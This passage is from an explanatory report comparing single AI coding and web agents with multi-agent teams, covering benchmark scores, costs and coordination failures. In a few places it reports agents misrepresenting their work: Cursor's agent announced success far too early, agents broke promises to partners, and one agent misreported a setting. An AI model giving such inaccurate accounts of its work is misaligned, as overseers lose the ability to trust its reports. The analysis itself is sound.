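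Moonshot trained only the agent that delegates. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, likewise trained only the planner, in a much smaller team with fixed roles. Their agents operate websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. At every step, a memory manager supplies notes from similar tasks that succeeded, a planner updates the plan and names the next subgoal, and an actor carries out the subgoal by clicking or typing. To find a surge protector with certain features, the planner may tell the actor to apply a price filter. A single agent in the same test kept rewording its search until it ran out of steps.

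To see which role needs the strongest model, Wu and colleagues enlarged the model behind one role at a time and fitted the success rate to

y = α · log(x) + β,

where x is the model's size. A larger α means that a bigger model helps more. It was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave 15.6. It would be strange if upgrading the planner alone really helped more than upgrading everything, so small differences between these coefficients mean little. The lines rest on only a few model sizes, and the size of the largest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, isn't public. The results do suggest that the memory manager can be small. The planner's advantage over the actor is less certain.

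Wu and colleagues then trained the planner by reinforcement learning on 320 web tasks while the other two agents stayed fixed. They also trained a single agent on the same tasks, the baseline missing from Moonshot's report. The table shows average success over nine groups of web tasks.

| Model | One agent | One agent, trained | Team | Team, planner trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 21.1% | 12.4% | 24.0% |
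| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

The trained team beat the trained single agent by 3 to 9 points. Part of that lead may come from the stored notes, which the single agent didn't have. For the newest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, dividing the roles helped a lot, but training the planner added only 0.6 points.

Some of the gains from training may also reflect the grader's biases, because the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, supplied the rewards in training and graded most of the test tasks. It matched human graders on 88.3% of a sample, but a planner can still learn to produce results that the grader wrongly scores highly. On 100 Wikipedia questions, where the grader compared answers with known ones, training raised the 3B team's score from 15% to 23% and the 7B team's from 41% to 44%, but lowered the 8B team's from 54% to 51%. The planners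 hadn't trained on Wikipedia, which could also explain why they improved less there.

Wu and colleagues report running time but not token use. The trained 7B team averaged 173 seconds per task across four websites, compared with 168 for the untrained single agent. Since the team makes three model calls per step, it presumably needed fewer steps. The team was faster than the single agent on Amazon, slower on Coursera and Allrecipes, and about the same on Google Maps.

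### Training both the planner and the actor

Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, train both agents. The high-level agent sets a subgoal, such as going to the kitchen to boil water. The low-level agent chooses actions, such as opening the door, and reports after each one whether it has reached the subgoal. The program calls the high-level agent again only when the subgoal has been reached, so that agent reads and writes far less than a planner that runs at every step. The high-level agent learns by imitating good subgoals, and the low-level agent learns by reinforcement learning, first from recorded attempts and then by practicing.

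Park and Kwon tested the pair in three text-based worlds. ScienceWorld has simple experiments, ALFWorld has household chores, and TextCraft has Minecraft-style recipes. The table gives scores and average tokens per task on ScienceWorld with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, first for kinds of task seen in training and then for new kinds.

| Method | Familiar: score | Tokens | New: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
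| One prompted agent (ReAct) | 23.2% | 18,971 | 10.3% | 68,031 |
| One trained agent (GRPO) | 33.2% | 11,145 | 4.6% | 9,878 |
| Earlier trained pair (Glider) | 60.5% | 14,717 | 34.4% | 20,940 |
| Multi² | 67.6% | 12,315 | 30.7% | 14,717 |

On familiar tasks, the pair used 35% fewer tokens than the prompted agent and about 10% more than the trained one. The prompted agent is easy to beat on token use because it rereads worked examples that a trained agent doesn't need. Some of the figures may be wrong. Glider and Multi² have the same token count, to two decimal places, in different columns, and another table in the paper lists the trained single agent at 25.8% on familiar tasks. Multi² also trails Glider on new ScienceWorld tasks, but it does much better in the other two worlds, scoring 56% against 38% on new ALFWorld tasks and 36% against 10% in TextCraft.

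A fairer test of dividing the work used the smaller Qwen2.5 3B and compared the pair with a single agent trained by the paper's own method. The single agent scored 56.0% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and the pair scored 60.7%, so most of the improvement over older single agents came from better training. When both roles shared one set of trained weights, the pair scored only 45.6%. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' planner and actor did no better than their untrained team when trained with shared weights. Splitting a small model into two roles seems to help only if each role has its own trained weights.

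The two studies differ on which role to train. In *Multi²*, bad subgoals caused only 2 of 54 failures on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 4 of 68 on new ones, so Park and Kwon concentrate on the actor. But their planner had already learned from good examples, and a plan like "find the credit card, then put it on the shelf" is hard to get wrong. On a shopping site, choosing the right filter is harder than clicking it. The mixed teams of Kim and colleagues scored slightly higher with the stronger model as workers, which also fits the idea that the role with the harder job matters more, since workers in a web search do most of the reading and judging. A designer should probably look at where a team fails before deciding which agent to improve.

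### Epoch AI's forecast a year later

Epoch AI was right about the timing, and K2.5 does choose its own helpers and their roles, but it learned only to delegate. Epoch AI also expected agents to cooperate by sharing promising ideas and to avoid interfering with one another. K2.5's subagents are frozen and each send one message to a lead, so they haven't learned either skill. The two smaller systems kept the fixed roles that Epoch AI expected to fade. Moonshot hasn't shown that training produces a better orchestrator than a good prompt does, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup in *SwarmBench* is a reason to doubt it. Anthropic documents how Claude's coding agent can call subagents but has published no evidence that it used reinforcement learning to train the model for this, though it may have.

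Epoch AI's main reservation was cost, because customers might accept a worse answer for less money, especially in consumer products. It expected valuable work, most clearly coding, to justify the expense. Moonshot's results don't test that expectation, because they leave out the swarm's token use and cover searching, downloading, reading and writing prose, where subagents can work without touching each other's files. In coding, as Epoch AI noted, each agent can change the files that another is working on.

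## Coding agents working in parallel on one large program

In early 2026, two companies each had a team of agents write a single large program. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Anthropic had 16 agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions.

Both teams used Git, the standard version control system, which stores a project's files and their history in a repository. Each programmer changes a private copy, saves the changes as a commit, and merges them into the shared version. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined code should be.

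### From locks to planners at Cursor

Cursor began with one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the agent lost track of the project and kept announcing success far too early. The company then tried a team of agents with equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. The file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

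Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Agents kept the lock on the shared file too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. If a task takes L minutes with the lock and W minutes without it, a team of any size can finish at most one task every L minutes, which is (L + W)/L times the speed of one agent. A speedup of two or three means that agents held the lock for a third to a half of each task's L + W minutes.

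Cursor then dropped the lock and let agents read the file freely, rejecting an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. Agents no longer had to wait, but they still chose small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for the hard parts, and work went on for long periods without progress.

Giving the agents separate roles solved most of this. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started with fresh agents.

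The follow-up post describes several more versions. In one, the whole team had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single lead had to plan, assign, review and merge the work, but it started doing the work itself or stopping at random. The final design keeps the planners and workers but drops the judge, because agents had become good enough at following instructions to completion. Each worker changes its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that requested the task one report that includes any concerns or departures from the plan. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

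The agents worked faster when Cursor tolerated some broken code. When every commit had to be perfect, one small error could stop all the agents, and many would try to fix it at once and overwrite one another's changes. Lin found that the number of errors stayed small and steady under the looser rule, but recommends a cleanup pass before release.

### The browser and what it cost

The browser run lasted about a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The agents made 10 million tool calls over the run and, at their peak, about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin puts token use in the trillions. Two trillion tokens would average 200,000 per tool call, so unless Lin's figure includes other runs, almost all of the tokens must come from agents rereading their context. Cursor didn't publish the cost, but two trillion tokens would cost $400,000 even if all of them were cached reads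 at Claude Fable 5.2's current price of $0.20 per million.

The result was a rough prototype. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that people were skeptical of Cursor's announcement because the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and when Willison followed them, the browser ran. It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Lin acknowledges that an early version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser, and blames the instructions Cursor gave the agents.

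A developer annoyed by the publicity then spent three days directing a single Codex agent to write a browser. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it displays ordinary web pages with 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The comparison is informal, because the two browsers don't do the same things and a person steered the small one throughout, but it shows that line count is a poor measure of how much a team has achieved.

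### Fewer commits and better code

Cursor's later results support the same conclusion. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares how an old and a new version of the team rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. The table shows the runs in which Grok 4.5 filled every role.

| | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
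| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old team had more than one conflict per commit, and three of its packages did the same kind of job. In the new version, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and no two planners may decide the same question. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other worker's change or abandon their own. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent splits it.

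After four hours, Cursor's new teams passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, and its old teams passed between 11% and 77%. All the new teams later reached 100%. Because Cursor changed many things at once, the results don't show which change mattered most.

Costs depended heavily on the workers' model. A team of only GPT-5.5 agents cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers, the total was $1,339, including $411 for the workers. According to Lin, a cheaper model can follow a strong planner's instructions once the planner has made the design decisions.

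### Sixteen agents and no orchestrator

Anthropic's compiler team used a much simpler system. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, gave each of 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents its own copy of a shared Git repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to the current_tasks folder. If another agent had already added that file, Git rejected the second claim and the agent had to pick another task. When it finished a task, the agent merged the others' latest changes into its copy, resolved any conflicts, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context.

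The agents had no leader and no way to message each other. They usually picked the next most obvious problem and left notes in the repository about progress and failed attempts. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or improving the documentation.

These claims are also locks, but each covers one task instead of the file that every agent needs, so an agent that holds a claim for hours blocks only that task.

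Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. That is about $10 per session, or $0.20 for each of the compiler's 100,000 lines. On average, the agents read about a million tokens per session and wrote about 70,000. An agent that writes that much would normally reread its history many times, so the input figure probably leaves out cached reads and shouldn't be compared with Cursor's trillions of tokens.

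The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*. But it relies on GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. By the end, new features often broke existing ones, and Carlini could not get the agents to fix several of these problems.

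### Why every agent hit the same bug

Most of Carlini's own work went into the tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Later, each could try to compile a different small open-source project. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which works only as a whole. One bug hid the others, so all 16 agents ran into it, fixed it in their own way and overwrote one another's fixes.

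Carlini made the work divisible again by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and only a random selection with the new compiler. Suppose the kernel has 3,000 files and the new compiler gets 12 of them wrong. Agents that use it on all 3,000 files all hit the same first bug. An agent that uses it on a random 150 gets 0.6 faulty files on average, so its kernel will often work, and if it breaks, the cause will usually differ from the one another agent is looking at. The agent can then switch half of the suspect files back to GCC and rebuild, repeating this until it has narrowed 150 files to one in about eight builds. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and the agents had to search for those pairs separately.

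This worked because a correct C compiler already existed. A team building something new would have no such reference and would need another way to test parts of the program separately.

### The missing single agent

Neither project gave one agent the same task and budget as its team. The projects show that teams can produce working software on this scale, but not that a team was necessary, or cheaper or faster than one agent. Cursor did run Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 "on their own" on SQLite but graded the results only informally. Even those runs may have used teams, since Lin also describes the all-GPT-5.5 team as "GPT-5.5 alone". In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, which describes another Cursor project, Lin and colleagues compared a team's code for graphics chips with code that one agent had optimized. The team's code did better on 149 of 235 problems, but the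 team had three weeks, and the researchers don't say how long the single agent had. The problems were also independent of one another, so the comparison didn't test how well agents work together on one program.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) provides a better comparison. It compares how well OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds whole programs alone and with permission to start subagents. On the NL2Repo benchmark, the agent gets a written specification. On ProgramBench, it also gets a finished copy of the program, which it can run but whose source code it can't see. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed over 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

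| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02, 27 min | 70.6%, $11.56, 19 min |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69, 39 min | 77.4%, $18.32, 40 min |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77, 18 min | 71.0%, $5.52, 24 min |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50, 61 min | 84.2%, $14.30, 52 min |

Subagents raised scores by one to five points but cost roughly three to four times as much, and they gave no advantage at equal cost. More than half of the largest gain, 4.7 points, came from a single task. Two runs of the same setup on the same task typically differed by seven points.

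Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because single agents stopped too soon. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding a short instruction telling a single agent to try out the finished program thoroughly before writing any code. On 16 hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the agent's score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. It is unclear whether newer models need subagents less. The researchers conclude that they do, because the average gain from subagents on these tasks fell to 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. But on the ten hard tasks in their random sample, the median gain grew from 2.0 points to 8.4.

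When Lyu and colleagues ran agents for many hours on three hard programs, the team finished clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost on one and behind on another. They also gave a single agent's unfinished code to either a new team or one agent whose context they cleared every three hours, and the two did about equally well at equal cost. Cursor and Carlini also kept restarting their agents, so some of a team's apparent benefit may come from fresh contexts. These programs were far smaller than a $20,000 compiler, though, and a single agent might do worse on a project that large.

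### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on small jobs chosen to overlap. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features that can coexist but often require changes to the same code. The average feature requires changing 52 lines. In the team setting, each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's changes. A program merges their work at the end and runs the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent implements both features.

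| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 42% less often than a single GPT-5 agent, even though each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions. The paired agents used up to 20% of their steps to send messages, which were divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. Messaging had no significant effect on success.

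The messages did reduce merge conflicts. After an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without. But CooperBench then repairs conflicts automatically, first by keeping both sides' lines and then with a small model trained to resolve them. After these repairs, both rates were 27.9%, so the messages helped GPT-5 pairs only by preventing conflicts that software could repair.

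One failed pair had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. One agent was adding an option to distinguish capital letters, off by default, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options, but it reported the first as on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, despite their long exchange. Cognition had warned about this kind of unspoken decision.

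Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for instance when a question got no answer. In a test added to the version of the paper presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, so the tasks can be divided successfully.

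### Later models on shared code

*CooperBench* tested models from 2025, and pairs have since improved. *Relic* (2026) reports that its pairs, working without a lead agent, succeeded on 79.1% of the 469 tasks left after its developers excluded broken ones. The best previously published results were 59.1% for a pair without a lead agent and 74.4% for a team with one. In a 47-task test that used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, a single agent solved 26 tasks, a standard pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. The standard pair still solved only half as many tasks as the single agent. Relic removed that loss, but its two-task advantage over the single agent could easily be chance.

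*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies how two agents interact while keeping their tasks the same. In "contradictory" tasks, two requests call for different changes to the same code, and a solution has to satisfy both. In "complementary" tasks, two pieces of code have to fit together. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks, with token use relative to one agent that gets both requests.

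| Setup | Contradictory | Cost | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, messages at agreed checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, messages plus the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
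| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

Exchanging messages recovered little of what the two agents lost by working in parallel. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, but the agents no longer saved time by working simultaneously. Six combinations of open models and coding tools showed the same pattern. Agents also did well when they could see their partner's full request, but on contradictory tasks they used 2.74 times as many tokens as one agent.

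### Why code and tests coordinate better than conversation

An agent that starts from its partner's finished code can read and run it, so it doesn't have to rely on the partner's description being accurate. In CooperBench, the agents saw only descriptions of each other's work until the final merge, when it was too late to fix anything. Carlini's agents also worked in parallel, but they merged after every task, so each regularly started from the others' code. That is probably much of the reason 16 agents could manage without messages.

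An agent can overwrite another agent's work even when it has access to the code. When Mediratta and colleagues also showed the second agent a history of the first one's edits, it overwrote those edits in 30% of handoffs, up from 15%. The agents seem to have treated edits that didn't serve their own request as mistakes. Tests that fail when a feature is removed offer some protection. Near the end of the compiler project, Carlini added automatic checks to stop new commits from breaking existing features.

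Parallel agents need tests that cover the combined program. On contradictory tasks, a single Opus 4.8 agent with the tests for both requests succeeded 98% of the time. Two parallel agents that each had only the tests for their own request succeeded 38% of the time, because code that passed one agent's tests could still be incompatible with the other's.

In Cursor's newer system, agents learn about changes to central code through failed builds. An agent that needs to change a central piece of code is allowed to break whatever depends on it, provided it leaves a comment explaining why. Any agent whose part no longer compiles finds the comment and adapts its own code, so only the affected agents have to read the explanation.

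## One coding agent against a team on fifty web applications

A web application is easier to divide than a compiler. It has a database, a browser interface, an API through which the interface reads and changes the data, and deployment files that start everything together. An orchestrator can give each part to a different agent, but the parts then have to work together. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 9, 2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 such applications, alone and as a team. Vals AI ran both the single agents and the teams at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. This makes it possible to compare paying for a team with paying for more thinking by one agent.

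### The instruction, the grading and the test

The applications come from a benchmark that *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) introduced in March. Each begins with a plain-language specification less than a page long. One describes Zeeter, a site where people post short messages, follow each other and comment. When the coding agent has finished, a second agent opens the application in a browser and uses it as a person would, for instance by signing up and posting a message. Tran and colleagues count 964 of these tests for 100 applications, with 10,131 steps in all, or about ten tests per application and ten steps per test.

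Until November, an application passed a test if 90% of the steps worked, according to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). An application's score is the share of tests it passes, and a setup's score is the average over the 50 applications.

In a team, the lead could run up to five subagents at once, and subagents could not start subagents of their own. Both leads got the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each part, and then integrate and verify the result. Otherwise, the single agents and the teams had the same prompt, working environment and grader. Each setup built each application once.

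The table gives the average score, average cost and median running time per application.

| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Change in score, with 95% interval | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12.4 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 11.9 min | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38.4 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 27.6 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | 1.8 |
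| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20.3 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 26.6 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 74.7 min | 93.2%, $122, 174.1 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | 5.1 |

The intervals come from a paired t-test. Some applications are harder than others for everyone, so Vals AI subtracted the single agent's score from the team's on each application and looked only at the differences. The test computes

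t = d̄ / (s/√50),

where d̄ is the average difference and s is how much the differences vary from one application to the next. For Sol at medium effort, the published interval implies that s is about 18 points and t about 2.9. If the team made no real difference, a result that extreme would turn up about once in 200 experiments (p = 0.005). Running four such tests raises the odds of a fluke, but the result survives even if p is multiplied by four.

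Sol's team gained an average of 7.3 points over the single agent, which is less than one additional test per application. An s of 18 points is roughly two of an application's ten tests in either direction, so the team probably did worse than the single agent on many applications.

The other three differences are not statistically significant. For Opus at medium effort, the interval rules out a gain of more than 2.5 points, but at maximum effort the team could plausibly have gained eight points or lost one. This uncertainty is partly due to the high starting scores. With 10.2 points left to gain, the test could have detected only an improvement of at least about five points, or half of the remaining failures. The Opus team removed a third of them, the same share as Sol's medium-effort team.

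Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that teams tend not to help once one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Following it would have meant rejecting all four teams, which would have been a mistake for Sol at medium effort.

### What a point costs

A customer using a single Sol agent at medium effort can pay for better applications in several ways. The cost per point below is the extra cost divided by the points gained.

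| Change | Points gained | Extra cost | Cost per point | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a team | 7.3 | $1.85 | $0.25 | 11.9 min |
| Raise effort to maximum | 11.4 | $3.60 | $0.32 | 38.4 min |
| Do both | 12.8 | $7.32 | $0.57 | 27.6 min |
| Switch to one Opus 5.5 agent, medium effort | 13.9 | $2.86 | $0.21 | 20.3 min |

The team looks slightly cheaper per point than more thinking, but the difference means little because the size of the team's gain is uncertain. If the true gain is anywhere in the interval from 2.3 to 12.4 points, the team costs between $0.15 and $0.80 per point.

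An equal-budget comparison would let the single agent spend $3.07, as the team did. Vals AI didn't run that comparison, but it tested the single agent at two effort levels, one costing less than $3.07 and one costing more. A straight line between those two results puts a single Sol agent at about 83.5% for $3.07, 1.4 points below the team. Extra thinking usually helps most at the start, so an intermediate effort level might well score above that line and match the team. There is therefore no good evidence that Sol's team scores higher than a single agent that spends the same amount on longer thinking.

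The team was faster. It took 12 minutes, while a single agent at that price would take about 26, going by the same line. At maximum effort, a single agent takes three times as long as the team. This speed is a reason to pay for the team only when someone is waiting for the prototype.

The last row of the table shows that a single Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than any Sol setup, cost less than Sol at maximum effort and took about half as long. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Agenten-Teams* that the two models ran in different harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop and supply its tools. That could explain part of the difference, but a customer can switch harnesses along with models and so could still choose the Opus setup.

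A single Opus agent cost almost six times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort and scored 1.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The maximum-effort Opus team had the best score of all eight setups, 93.2%. It scored 1.7 points higher than one Opus agent at medium effort but cost 30 times as much, or about $69 for each additional point.

The one clear gain, 7.3 points, may come partly from an instruction to verify the result, which the team leads received and the single agents apparently did not. Lyu and colleagues found that a sentence or two about thorough testing raised a single agent's score on hard programs by 6.7 points, at a far lower cost than subagents. They used an earlier Sol model and a different benchmark, but the two gains are similar in size. Rerunning the single Sol agent on all 50 applications with an instruction to verify its work would test this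 explanation for about $60, or somewhat more if the agent tested at length.

### Where the $122 went

Vals AI attributes most of the teams' extra cost to cached input. Every subagent keeps rereading its own copy of the specification and its own work so far. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

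This is the reverse of the simple example at the start, where splitting a job reduced the reading. Since reading grows roughly with the square of an agent's steps, the token counts give a rough idea of how many extra steps the team must have taken. Let the single agent take k steps and let n subagents take m steps each, all adding text at the same rate. Ignoring the starting prompts,

n·m² / k² = 224/55 ≈ 4.1.

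With five subagents, m is about 0.9k, so each subagent would have taken nearly as many steps on its part as the single agent took on the whole application. With ten subagents spread over several rounds, each would have taken about 64% as many. In both cases, the team did several times the work but produced only a few more working features, so much of that work was probably checking and redoing.

Cached reading is cheap, however, and at list prices it accounts for well under half of the $98 cost difference between the two setups. In early October Anthropic charged $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5. At that price, the team's 241 million tokens would cost about $48 and the single agent's 55 million would cost $11, a difference of $37.

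The token counts are medians and the costs are averages, so a few very long builds could account for some of the gap. The rest must come from tokens that cost more than cached reads. Output costs $20 per million tokens, and writing to the cache costs $5, which is 25 times the price of reading from it. The write price applies to everything a subagent loads, and it applies again if the lead agent's cache expires while it waits. The statement that cached input explains the cost is therefore fair if it includes writing to the cache, but rereading alone probably doesn't explain it.

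One Opus team ran out of time while still verifying, and Vals AI estimated its cost at $189. Leaving that team out would lower the average cost only from $122 to about $121.

### One split or several waves

The two leads followed the same instruction in different ways. Within the first few minutes, Sol's lead divided the application among subagents that worked in parallel, and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a contract, a shared description of how the parts would fit together. It then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

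Running time depends on the critical path. Suppose one agent needs 24 minutes to build an application and 6 to test it, for a total of 30. A lead that works like Sol's spends 2 minutes splitting the job, waits 12 for the slowest subagent and tests for 6, for a total of 20. A lead that works like Opus's spends 5 minutes on the contract, then waits 12 for the builders, 8 for the testers, 6 for repairs and 6 for a second round of tests. That takes 37 minutes, even though several agents work during every wave, because each wave has to wait for the one before.

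At maximum effort, Sol's team finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for one agent. This speedup of 1.4 is about half the maximum implied by Park and colleagues' dependency measurements for long coding sessions. At medium effort, the team saved only half a minute on a twelve-minute job, presumably because splitting and reassembling the application took up much of the time. Opus's team took 31% longer than one agent at medium effort. At maximum effort, it took nearly three hours, 2.3 times as long as one agent. Cornelißen's headline that agent teams bring more speed and seldom more quality fits Sol much better than Opus.

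Opus's procedure is reasonable, because a contract settles in advance the kind of unspoken decision that Cognition warned about, such as the name of a field that the interface and the API must share. Vals AI chose web applications partly because mismatches in these decisions directly lower the score. But a single Opus agent already passed more than 90% of the tests at medium effort, so the contract and the extra testers had few mistakes to prevent. They might have helped Sol more, since it had more room to improve, but nobody has tried them with Sol. Because the model, the harness and the way of dividing the work all changed together, it isn't possible to tell from the experiment which of them made Opus's teams slow.

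### A stricter grader and newer models

Vals AI cautions that all of these results come from one kind of work, building full web applications. That work ought to suit teams fairly well, yet the results still resemble those of Lyu and colleagues, who found small gains at several times the cost on other programs. Each setup was run only once, which is a smaller weakness than it sounds because each run covered 50 applications and the spread used in the t-test already includes the luck of individual builds. But without repeated runs, nobody can say on which applications a team reliably helps.

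Lenient grading was part of the reason the top scores in October left little room for improvement. On November 23, Vals AI began requiring every step of a test to succeed, repaired or removed faulty steps, and added a second model that reviews each failure before it counts. Under these rules, a single Opus 5.5 agent scores 78.5% on the public leaderboard and a single GPT-6 Sol agent scores 71.6%. These scores come from separate builds in another harness, OpenHands, so the drop from October isn't due to grading alone. Still, a team would now have at least twice as much room to improve on a single Opus agent as it had in October.

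It is hard to guess whether a team would use that room. The old rule allowed one broken step in ten, so October's scores understated the value of a team's testers if they mostly catch small faults. The scores also overstated how well teams did if agents working separately leave small mismatches behind. Vals AI could find out by regrading the team-built applications under the new rules, but its leaderboard lists only single agents. No replication of the team experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

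The leaderboard shows how quickly the other ways of raising the score change. GPT-6 Sol cost $26.36 per application there, more than five times its maximum-effort cost in October, so the choice of harness and settings can affect cost more than adding a team did. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scores 79.5% in the same harness for $3.23 per application. That is 7.9 points more than GPT-6 Sol at about an eighth of the cost, and the gain is slightly larger than the one from adding a team in October.

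## Peer agents that share a forum

The web-application teams each had a lead, but agents can also work as equals who post to a forum they can all read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with such groups, which the company calls swarms. With a forum, agents don't have to message each peer separately, but each may still have to read everything the others write.

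### A search for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings on the forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also used its simpler method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code without communicating with the others.

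With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm used 102,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used 310,000, which looks like a threefold advantage for the swarm.

But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the swarm's 266 finds lay outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core. The swarm found roughly 133 flaws there, or one per 203,000 tokens, even counting the tokens it used elsewhere. That is a third fewer tokens per flaw than the independent agents needed, but a count as small as 21 could easily have been 15 or 28 by luck, so the difference is weak evidence for the swarm.

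The experiment also changed two things at once, because the swarm had both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search. A third group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would show what the messages contributed. The forum may have helped by stopping agents from reporting the same flaw many times. Anthropic says the swarm's agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. It expects such coordination to beat uncoordinated search in the future.

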